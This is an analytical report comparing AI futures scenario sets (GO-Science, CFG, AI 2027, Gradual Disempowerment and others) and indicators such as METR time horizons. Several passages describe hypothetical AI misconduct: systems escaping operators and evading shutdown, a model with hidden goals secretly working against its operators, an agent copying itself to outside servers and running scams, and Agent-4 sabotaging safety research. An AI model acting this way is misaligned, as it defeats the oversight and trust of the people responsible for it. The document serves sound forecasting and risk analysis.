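The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used this method hurriedly in 2023 to prepare for that November's AI Safety Summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) drew on more than 70 experts. The team listed 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It then tested the 32 combinations of these five and kept 13. Experts voted to help pick the five scenarios they found most diverse and interesting.

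Thirteen of 32 is 41 per cent, far above Ritchey's usual range. There are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13, so logic left the voters a wide choice. Voting for diversity helps readers to think more widely, but it means that the number of scenarios of a given kind doesn't indicate how likely that kind is. If four of the 13 had been slight variations on the most likely future, voters looking for contrast would probably have kept only one.

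The selection can also affect the lessons people draw. GO-Science scored each finished scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, and none scored above 3 for global cooperation. The report then concluded that any better future would likely involve stronger international collaboration, because AI was harder to manage without it in every scenario. That may well be right, but the set included no highly cooperative world for comparison.

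### AI Scenarios 2030

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates the set. The team made job displacement a separate uncertainty because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. They also rewrote the evidence and the stories, and defined a five-point scale for each of the six uncertainties. Four of the five scenarios are based on the 2023 set, so the earlier vote still influences which scenarios are included.

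In the scenarios, progress in AI capability slows, continues or takes off. A higher distribution score means that more companies and countries compete at the frontier and more people can use the best systems.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
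| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 as developers run short of computing power and good data. AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly match the best private ones. Many businesses benefit, cyberattacks multiply, and some AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown.

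In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, humans supervise most of that work, allied countries share safety standards and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and employers replace staff quickly. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and the fall in their spending cancels out almost all the growth expected from AI.

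In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and leading US companies controls the best systems, with China close behind. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training, and its operators, under pressure to win the race, have given it control of critical systems.

GO-Science does not say how likely each scenario is, arguing that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. The scenarios also overlap, and the real world may mix them or move from one to another, so "the probability of Slow Burn" has no clear meaning until someone defines what would count as Slow Burn. However, GO-Science does expect frontier AI to remain in the hands of a few companies until 2030, which is a reason to think Open Frontier is less likely than the others.

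The GO-Science scenarios leave out new UK policy so that departments can add their own and see what difference it makes. A scenario that already included a new tax on AI profits would be of little use for testing one. But although other governments act in the scenarios, every scenario assumes that the British government does nothing new about AI before 2030, which GO-Science itself called implausible in the first report. In 2023 the team also excluded largely benign futures, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would need policy. The Augmented Growth scenario partly corrects this.

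The update also removed some combinations of capability, access and use. A 2023 scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and only 2 for use. GO-Science merged it into Take-Off, where access is restricted and adoption is high, and cut the capability score of Open Frontier's predecessor from 3 to 1. As a result, none of the five updated scenarios shows a world in which the most capable AI is freely available or little used, although GO-Science acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption.

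The table also pairs the highest capability only with the lowest security, so it includes no scenario in which a government has an extremely capable AI that does exactly what it is told. The AGI-enforced constitution that Finnveden and colleagues describe relies on that combination, which may matter more for the far future than anything in the table.

### Pace and concentration

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, built a larger set between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered to decisions and were as independent as possible. The team turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding safety agreement. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers.

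CFG describes four rules for removing combinations. Together they leave 210, or 41 per cent, the same share as in the first British set. The team then grouped these into about ten storylines and judged which ones it had to include. As in the British case, much of the selection depended on people's sense of what was worth writing about.

Some of the rules are debatable. CFG ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research because it thought AI would not otherwise become urgent enough for national security. But governments can race towards a capability because they expect it, even before anybody has it. CFG also excluded scenarios with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, and said it did so on grounds of relevance, not improbability.

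A third rule excludes worlds where one developer leads everyone by at least a year, the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and there is no treaty. Read literally, this excludes a world where a Chinese developer leads by a year, because the best American developer is then behind and so "less than a year ahead". CFG probably did not intend this, because its explanation refers to an American lead of at least a year.

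CFG's *The future of AI* simplifies the key uncertainties for readers into two axes: whether progress becomes fast through automated research or stays gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. Each of its five scenarios has two endings.

| Scenario | Central situation | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
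| Big AI | A few companies dominate | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Incidents lead to international cooperation | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete through state-backed projects | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | AI research becomes fully automated | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

The paired endings show how much can depend on one event. In Plateau, a company gambles on a training run five times larger than any public model's. If the run fails, investors leave and society gets time to adapt to useful but modest AI. The ending is worse if the run succeeds, because a rival soon releases an open-weight model of similar ability, other people strip out its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

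Two yes-or-no axes make only four combinations, so they cannot separate five scenarios. In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to outside servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, which frightens governments into cooperating. Neither axis covers political reactions like this. CFG also writes policy into its scenarios. This lets it describe a licensing treaty and what follows, but makes the treaty's effect hard to isolate, because Licensed utopia also depends on a scientific breakthrough in detecting deception by AI.

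Each set makes distinctions that the other omits. CFG treated job losses as a consequence of other factors and dropped them from its core list, whereas GO-Science gives two worlds the same capability but very different labour markets. But CFG assesses separately whether AI systems share their developers' goals and whether safeguards stop people from misusing them, while GO-Science combines the two in one security score. In Take-Off, the leading systems resist users' attempts to bypass their safeguards but secretly work against their operators, a difference that a security score of 1 cannot express.

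### Who decides what is plausible

In the first British report, "plausible" meant that the experts consulted "generally felt these scenarios could happen". This standard depends on who is consulted, and other groups may disagree. GO-Science also commissioned workshops with 32 members of the public, who thought workforce disruption was inevitable but were divided over whether AI might disappoint. The sample was small, and the organisers had told participants that the scenarios focused on risks.

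The choice of experts can change which scenarios are written. CFG first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Outside reviewers argued that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, and CFG wrote both endings. Its group of 20 excluded people working directly in the AI industry, whereas GO-Science's reviewers in 2026 included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. At least two people, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, advised both projects, so agreement between the two sets of scenarios is weaker evidence than if the projects had shared no advisers.

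*Polyscene* (2026) applies stricter tests, borrowed from computer planning and storytelling. Every action must be possible when it happens, serve a goal of whoever takes it and connect causally to the rest of the story, and the plot must not loop. A cartel may be able to impose an embargo, but the story must also give it a reason to do so. In GO-Science's Take-Off, developers dismiss safety concerns because they fear losing a race, which is a believable motive. The analyst still decides what each character wants, though.

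Another approach is to grade the evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a scale from highly plausible to highly implausible, and rates none of the properties it assesses above "weakly plausible". A scenario with a low grade can still belong in a planning set, because a government may want to prepare for a catastrophe even when the evidence for it is weak. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises planners to choose scenarios that are consequential and challenging as well as plausible, and warns against planning around comfortable futures that merely seem probable.

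Plausibility is therefore a judgement about which stories deserve attention, and the true future can fall outside the set. GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of each scenario, but that holds only if the experts chose the right uncertainties and set the extremes wide enough. In the first set, the capability range for 2030 proved too low within three years. Its lower extreme was AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight, but by 2026 GO-Science was describing systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help.

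### From 2030 to the far future

A scenario for 2030 can affect later centuries if something in it makes some long-run outcomes much harder to reach. In dynamical-systems terms, the British scenarios describe possible starting points, not attractors, and GO-Science expects that the world could move from one to another. The consistency test cannot show where any of them leads, because two conditions that can coexist for a year may still undermine each other within ten.

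The team adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario and warns that uncertainty grows quickly over that period. Some of these outlooks describe events that might be permanent. In Take-Off, AI systems could take extreme measures to keep or gain power, and in the worst case threaten humanity's existence. The American partnership could also restrict access to its best systems and extend its lead over every other country. The scenarios do not address the arguments about lock-in, which bear on whether that lead would last for centuries.

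Slow progress need not make the far future safer either, since it may only postpone the decisive events and change who is in charge when they happen. In the outlook for Slow Burn, developers may find a new design that produces a sudden breakthrough after institutions have stopped expecting one. China might also overtake the United States before transformative AI arrives.

### The slower scenarios in 2026

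Recent measurements already count against the slower scenarios. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, of the longest software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. The time a person would need for these tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. The report also gives a slower rate of one doubling about every seven months, but even then AI would reach tasks of a full working month in the spring of 2028.

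In the slow trajectory, AI in 2030 completes coding tasks that would take an experienced person days. But the same report cites early signs, from April 2026, that AI could already do some coding tasks lasting weeks, so this part of Slow Burn and Open Frontier was nearly out of date when GO-Science published it. The middle trajectory, in which AI completes tasks of a month or longer in 2030, also looks cautious for a future in which progress merely continues. GO-Science warns that METR's figures cover well-defined software work and do not imply the same independence elsewhere.

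Slow Burn dates its slowdown to after 2028, so rapid progress in 2026 does not rule one out. But after such progress, a slowdown would begin from a higher level than the scenario describes.

The claims in CFG's Plateau scenario are earlier and have held up less well. It was right that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026. In the scenario, funding for huge data centres also becomes harder to secure in late 2025, and by late 2026 investment is scarce and progress has levelled off further. But GO-Science reports that the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, that leading developers' revenues were multiplying each year, and that ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025.

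When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and dropped the slower scenarios, keeping only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The evidence on capability supports that choice, but Slow Burn is also the only scenario in which laws, public opposition and unreliable systems keep adoption low, and capable AI could still meet some of those obstacles. A department planning for them would need to combine low adoption with much stronger AI than Slow Burn assumes, as GO-Science did in its 2023 scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI.

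## Models that divide the future into phases

A phase model puts different worlds in order and gives the condition that ends each one, whereas the British and Belgian scenario sets present their worlds as alternatives. A war economy is a phase because military need drives it and peace ends it. The years 1939 to 1945 are a date range, because they would have ended at the same time even if the fighting had continued. A surrender is a milestone, an event that may end a phase but has no duration of its own. The forces within a phase often end it, whereas a system tends to stay in an attractor.

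A phase model can be right about the order of events even if all its dates are wrong. It fails if the condition for leaving a phase is met but the next phase does not follow.

### Capability milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Four capability milestones divide the story into phases with different driving forces, although the paper does not use the word "phase".

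| What drives progress | Milestone that ends the phase | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers with AI assistants and growing computing power | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| AI coders, with humans judging what to study | Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 |
| AI researchers, held back mainly by computing power | Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 |
| AI vastly better at research than any human | Superintelligence | December 2027 |

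The milestones have fairly exact definitions. According to *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast.

The phases get shorter because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI yields as much progress in algorithms as a week and a half without it. In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a tenfold multiplier makes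 AI as a whole improve about five times as fast.

The team dated each milestone by estimating how long the step would take if only humans did the research, then dividing by the multiplier. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher a 15 per cent chance of taking no time at all. Otherwise, the median is 4 years of human-only research, with an 80 per cent range of 1.5 to 10 years. At a constant multiplier of 5, those 4 years would take almost ten months. The step takes only five months in the story, but the multiplier keeps rising during that time. If it rises steadily between the values for March, June and August, the five months produce as much progress as about 4.7 years of human-only research, so the story is consistent with the estimate.

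The next step, from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, is harder to believe. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that this step is estimated to take 19 years with human researchers alone. In the story it takes about three months, which requires an average speedup of about 76 times. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the total gain. If a tenth of AI research had to proceed at human speed, the speedup could never exceed 10 times, and the step would take at least 1.9 years.

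Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for such bottlenecks. In March 2027 of their scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. The dispute is about how severe the bottlenecks will be, which nobody has measured because the AI systems in question do not exist yet. According to a disclaimer added in December 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think the advances they place in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

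### From estimates to a story

The forecasters dated the first milestone with a different calculation, extending the trend in METR's task-length measurements and then adding time for the gap between METR's tests and real work. Their three overall forecasts had medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033, but 2027 was among the most likely single years in every forecast based on the models. The medians are later because many later years, each fairly unlikely, together hold much of the probability. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

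Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A story needs details that a forecast can leave open, and each added detail makes the whole story less probable. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the team had given one particular AI goal a chance of maybe 10 or 20 per cent, because an AI's exact goal is hard to predict.

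The story splits into two endings in October 2027. OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, but the evidence is circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests they had been sabotaging it. An employee leaks a memo to the press, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that a Chinese rival is two months behind. The team first wrote the "race" ending, which it considered more plausible, and then a "slowdown" ending in which humans stay in control.

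In Alexander's summary, misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once enough of the economy runs without them. If the AI is aligned, power ends up with a few dozen technology magnates and government officials. Either outcome might last, for the reasons discussed under lock-in. A human decision in the middle of a phase, rather than the sequence of phases, determines which one occurs.

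The order of the capability milestones is partly a matter of definition. A superhuman AI researcher can do every cognitive task in AI research, including coding, so it cannot arrive before a superhuman coder. The two could arrive at the same time, which would skip the second phase, and the 15 per cent chance of a zero-year step is the chance of this happening. A company cannot undo a milestone, but it can reverse a phase if it stops using the system that drives it. OpenBrain's safety team proposes this when it asks to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3.

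The acceleration also has a limit. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that halves every year but could halve only five to ten more times before reaching physical limits. With a multiplier of 100, those halvings would take 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off.

Small changes to the first phase can move everything after it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The section on prediction covers how well the story's dates have held up.

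### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future with no intelligence explosion and no plot by AIs to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed human work. AI could remove that need one job at a time.

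About 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. Most people can buy things because they can do useful work. If companies replace workers with AI, households have less to spend and businesses have less reason to make what people want. A company that insists on human decisions falls behind competitors that let AI decide. People who expect automation also invest less in their own skills, which makes them easier to replace.

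Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. In culture, ideas that badly damaged the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. An idea that AI systems create and pass on to one another could survive however much it harmed people.

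These changes reinforce one another. An AI company can spend its profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, win looser regulation, and earn larger profits. Some remedies only shift the problem from one part of society to another. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, households can keep spending, but they then rely on a state that no longer needs them.

As with the feedback that Williams describes, the outcome depends on how strong the loop is. Suppose that each point of economic influence people lose causes them to lose half a point of political influence, and vice versa. An initial economic loss of 10 points then leads to a political loss of 5, a further economic loss of 2.5, and so on, until the total economic loss levels off at about 13.3 points. If each point lost instead caused the loss of a full point, the losses would continue until people had no influence left.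 Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate these strengths. Their argument does not require a runaway loop, because AI keeps improving and so keeps applying new pressure, but without one the decline depends on that pressure continuing.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food, land or energy. The paper presents these as a milder and a more extreme outcome, not as successive phases. Moving from the first to the second would require a further cause, such as AI businesses outbidding people for land and energy. A government that protected human incomes and basic supplies might prevent this. The model has a driving force but no exit condition, because the paper leaves the thresholds beyond which human influence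 is critically weakened as a question for research.

The change may also be hard to notice as it happens. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task.

### Harms that build up to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes it in one sudden event. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes an abrupt and irreversible collapse.

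Her illustration, set in 2040, combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and fake material has made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, earlier disinformation makes cooperation harder, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

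The harms in the first phase can arrive in any order, as long as society is fragile when the trigger comes. A healthy society hit by the same attack might have a terrible month and then repair the damage. The exit condition is therefore fragility combined with a shock, which is hard to recognise beforehand without a way to measure fragility. Kasirzadeh says that setting such thresholds is outside the scope of her paper and that modelling the changing feedbacks remains a major challenge. Her diagram includes temporary recoveries, so the first phase can partly reverse. A superintelligence could also cut it short by acting before the other harms had built up.

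She considers the objection that earlier societies collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because the world economy recovered from the pandemic. For a collapse to be permanent, something would also have to prevent rebuilding, and the pandemic is not an example of that.

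The two gradual accounts are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows Kasirzadeh in defining gradual loss of control as a weakening that lasts until a critical event. But its flowchart follows Kulveit and colleagues, going from widespread AI use to job losses to people who cannot afford to survive. In that sequence, the trend ends in catastrophe without needing a trigger.

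### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects to both accounts for a different reason, arguing that they treat society as a passive audience. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down, along with collective action and open conflict. Workers, voters and governments respond to what they think AI is doing and what they expect it to do next.

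The examples range from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and people who have lost their jobs to AI. Countries would also diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently. This divergence is a reason to doubt that disempowerment would be global.

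Jedlička's main proposal is a "social singularity", a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. It could come before any superintelligence exists and even prevent one. In a phase model, this would be an additional phase driven by expectation, and it could end in a ban, a war or a return to the previous course. A forecast of disempowerment could then turn out wrong because it alarmed people enough to prevent the disempowerment.

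Kulveit and colleagues had already partly answered this in 2025, arguing that people may notice what is happening and still fail to stop it, because a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI falls behind those that do not. Stronger surveillance and automated police could also make protest ineffective. Jedlička's own historical account partly supports this answer, since the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The claim that both accounts use only harmful feedback is also too strong in the case of Kasirzadeh, who describes a threshold past which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage.

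The objection still exposes a gap in both accounts, because neither estimates how strong resistance would be. In the loop described above, enough resistance could turn a runaway decline into a limited one. Jedlička does not estimate its strength either, and accepts that the gradual scenarios might unfold much as described for a long time before an upheaval interrupted them.

### A thousand years of collapse and recovery

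The accounts so far contain few equations. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten futures for civilisation over 1,000 years, partly to work out how often aliens could detect a civilisation like ours. Each future alternates between an active phase and a dormant one. During an active year, technology *T* and the stock of resources *R* change as follows:

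T(t+1) = T(t) + r

R(t+1) = R(t) − δ

Here *r* is the yearly growth in technology and δ is the yearly use of resources. The active phase ends when resources run out or when a random disaster strikes, which has probability *h* each year. At that point technology falls to a fraction c_f of its former level and resources fall to zero. Nothing changes for r_d years. Resources then return to a fraction r_f of the original stock R₀, and a new active phase begins.

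Blanco and colleagues ran each future 200 times with small random changes to most of the parameters. The table gives six of the ten.

| Future | R₀ | δ | r_f | r_d (years) | h | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.99 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 0.35 | 70 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 0.35 | 70 | 0 | 0.87 |
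| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 60 | 0.001 | 0.57 |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 100 | 0 | 0.38 |

Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. Big Brother is Watching, an authoritarian world short of resources, collapsed almost ten times on average.

A reader can reproduce some of these results by hand. Living with the Land has no random disasters, so the first collapse comes after 600/2.5 = 240 years. After 100 dormant years, a tenth of the stock returns and lasts 24 years. If this cycle repeats until the year 1000, there are 384 active years, or 38 per cent, which matches the simulation. The long first period raises this share. Each later cycle has only 24 active years in 124, so over a much longer period the share would fall towards 19 per cent.

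The results therefore depend heavily on the parameters, most of which are assumptions. Blanco and colleagues took the growth rates from earlier scenario work and derived the rest from each future's storyline. For example, they assumed that rule by one person allows recovery in 40 to 60 years and rule by a few in 50 to 100. They state that the values they linked to types of government are "not based on empirical observation" and are meant to explore contrasting paths. Golden Age never collapses because they set both its resource use and its disaster risk to zero.

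This limits what the simulations can support. Blanco and colleagues conclude that a civilisation's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design", but they chose how much luck each future would involve. They also find that resource use and the recovery fraction usually matter most, and suggest that cutting consumption may be at least as important as reducing existential hazards. But every disaster in their equations is temporary and extinction cannot happen, so the model leaves out the main reason for worrying about existential hazards.

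Technology has no effect on survival either, because *T* does not appear in the rule for resources or in the conditions for collapse. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that new technology could open up new resources, and that steady growth poorly describes a breakthrough such as AGI. Their model leaves out the acceleration that AI 2027 depends on.

The rules fix the order of the phases, so dormancy always follows collapse and recovery always follows dormancy. A future can skip dormancy only if the modeller sets the delay to zero. The full cycle can be an attractor even though no single phase is. For example, with the values for Living with the Land and no random variation, technology settles into a cycle that peaks at about 18 per cent of its starting level, and it would approach the same cycle from a higher or lower start.

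### Phase transitions in physics and in history

In a physical "phase transition", such as water freezing, a small change in temperature gives the whole substance different properties. Physicists can derive such transitions from how molecules interact. A model of civilisation would need a comparable rule of change, one whose behaviour alters at a critical value. In the two-state equation, that value is the pressure at which the lower stable state disappears.

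AI 2027 has no such value. When OpenBrain fully automates coding, its multiplier is 4, up from 3 two months earlier. The milestones mark points on an accelerating curve and are useful for forecasting, but the rule of change is the same before and after each one.

Kasirzadeh comes closer to the physical idea. She compares the final collapse to glass shattering under pressure and mentions catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps caused by gradual change. But she does not apply the theory in detail because that would be too technical for her paper, so the critical threshold remains an analogy. Kulveit and colleagues treat tipping points as something for researchers to look for.

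Blanco and colleagues calculate boundaries between different kinds of future. In Ouroboros, low resource use appears to prevent collapse altogether, but only because the simulation ends before the first collapse. The simulation runs for 1,000 years, and a stock of 800 lasts longer than that if yearly use is below 0.8. The boundary therefore depends on the simulation's length, and would fall to 0.4 if the simulation ran for 2,000 years.

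## Indicators that show which future is arriving

Most long-run models of civilisation do not give dates, so people who use them need indicators of which future is arriving. Many indicators are nearly useless because they would appear in almost any future. An indicator is more useful for telling two scenarios apart when it is much more likely to appear in one than in the other.

### How much a sign can change an estimate

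Suppose a government sees a 40 per cent chance of a fast scenario, in which AI takes over most AI research within three years, and a 60 per cent chance of a slow one. Spending on data centres then reaches a new record. Officials think this had a probability of 0.8 under the fast scenario and 0.6 under the slow one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the fast scenario is now

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 0.47

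The estimate has moved only from 40 to 47 per cent. If the officials had instead seen a sign with a probability of 0.8 under the fast scenario and 0.1 under the slow one, the estimate would have risen to 0.32/0.38, or 84 per cent. Both signs are equally likely under the fast scenario, so the results differ only because the second sign is less likely under the slow one.

The estimate also falls if a sign fails to appear, to 13 per cent for the stronger sign and 25 per cent for the weaker one. The weaker sign's absence changes the estimate more than its presence would have.

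Several weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. Four independent signs like the spending record would raise the estimate from 40 to 68 per cent. Measures of AI progress are often not independent. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that METR's task-length results correlate fairly well with Anthropic's index of AI capability, perhaps because both depend heavily on coding. Anyone who counts them as two independent signs will be too confident.

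How useful an indicator is also depends on which scenarios people want to tell apart. The table uses the scores that GO-Science gave its five scenarios for 2030.

| Indicator | Scenarios it can separate | Scenarios it cannot easily separate |
|---|---|---|
| Task length and research speed-up | Slow Burn and Take-Off | Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy |
| AI companies' revenue | Slow Burn and Transformation Economy | Augmented Growth and Take-Off |
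| Labour's share of income | Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy | Transformation Economy and Take-Off |
| Concentration of AI development | Open Frontier and Transformation Economy | Transformation Economy and Take-Off |
| International agreements | Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy | Transformation Economy and Take-Off |

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known indicator of AI capability is the "time horizon", which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to attempt a large set of software tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success.

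The horizon measures how difficult a task is rather than how long the AI works. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. Task lengths are based on the time a capable newcomer would need, which is longer than someone who already knew the project would take.

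METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results for public models. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

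These figures add to the evidence against GO-Science's slower scenarios. At this pace, two more doublings would take a little over seven months and extend the horizon from a working week to about a month, a level that even the middle trajectory does not reach until 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about an earlier update, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) used a large share of computing budgets. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

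The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could really be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

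The same proportional increase in task length also does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it matters less for recent models, which passed that range long ago.

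A larger limitation of time horizons is that they work best for tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. In AI 2027, AI takes over coding first and judgement about what to study later. Time horizons are good evidence of progress in coding, but much weaker evidence of progress in that kind of judgement.

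### The speed-up of AI research

A more direct test of the fast scenarios is whether AI is making AI research faster. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved on a capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

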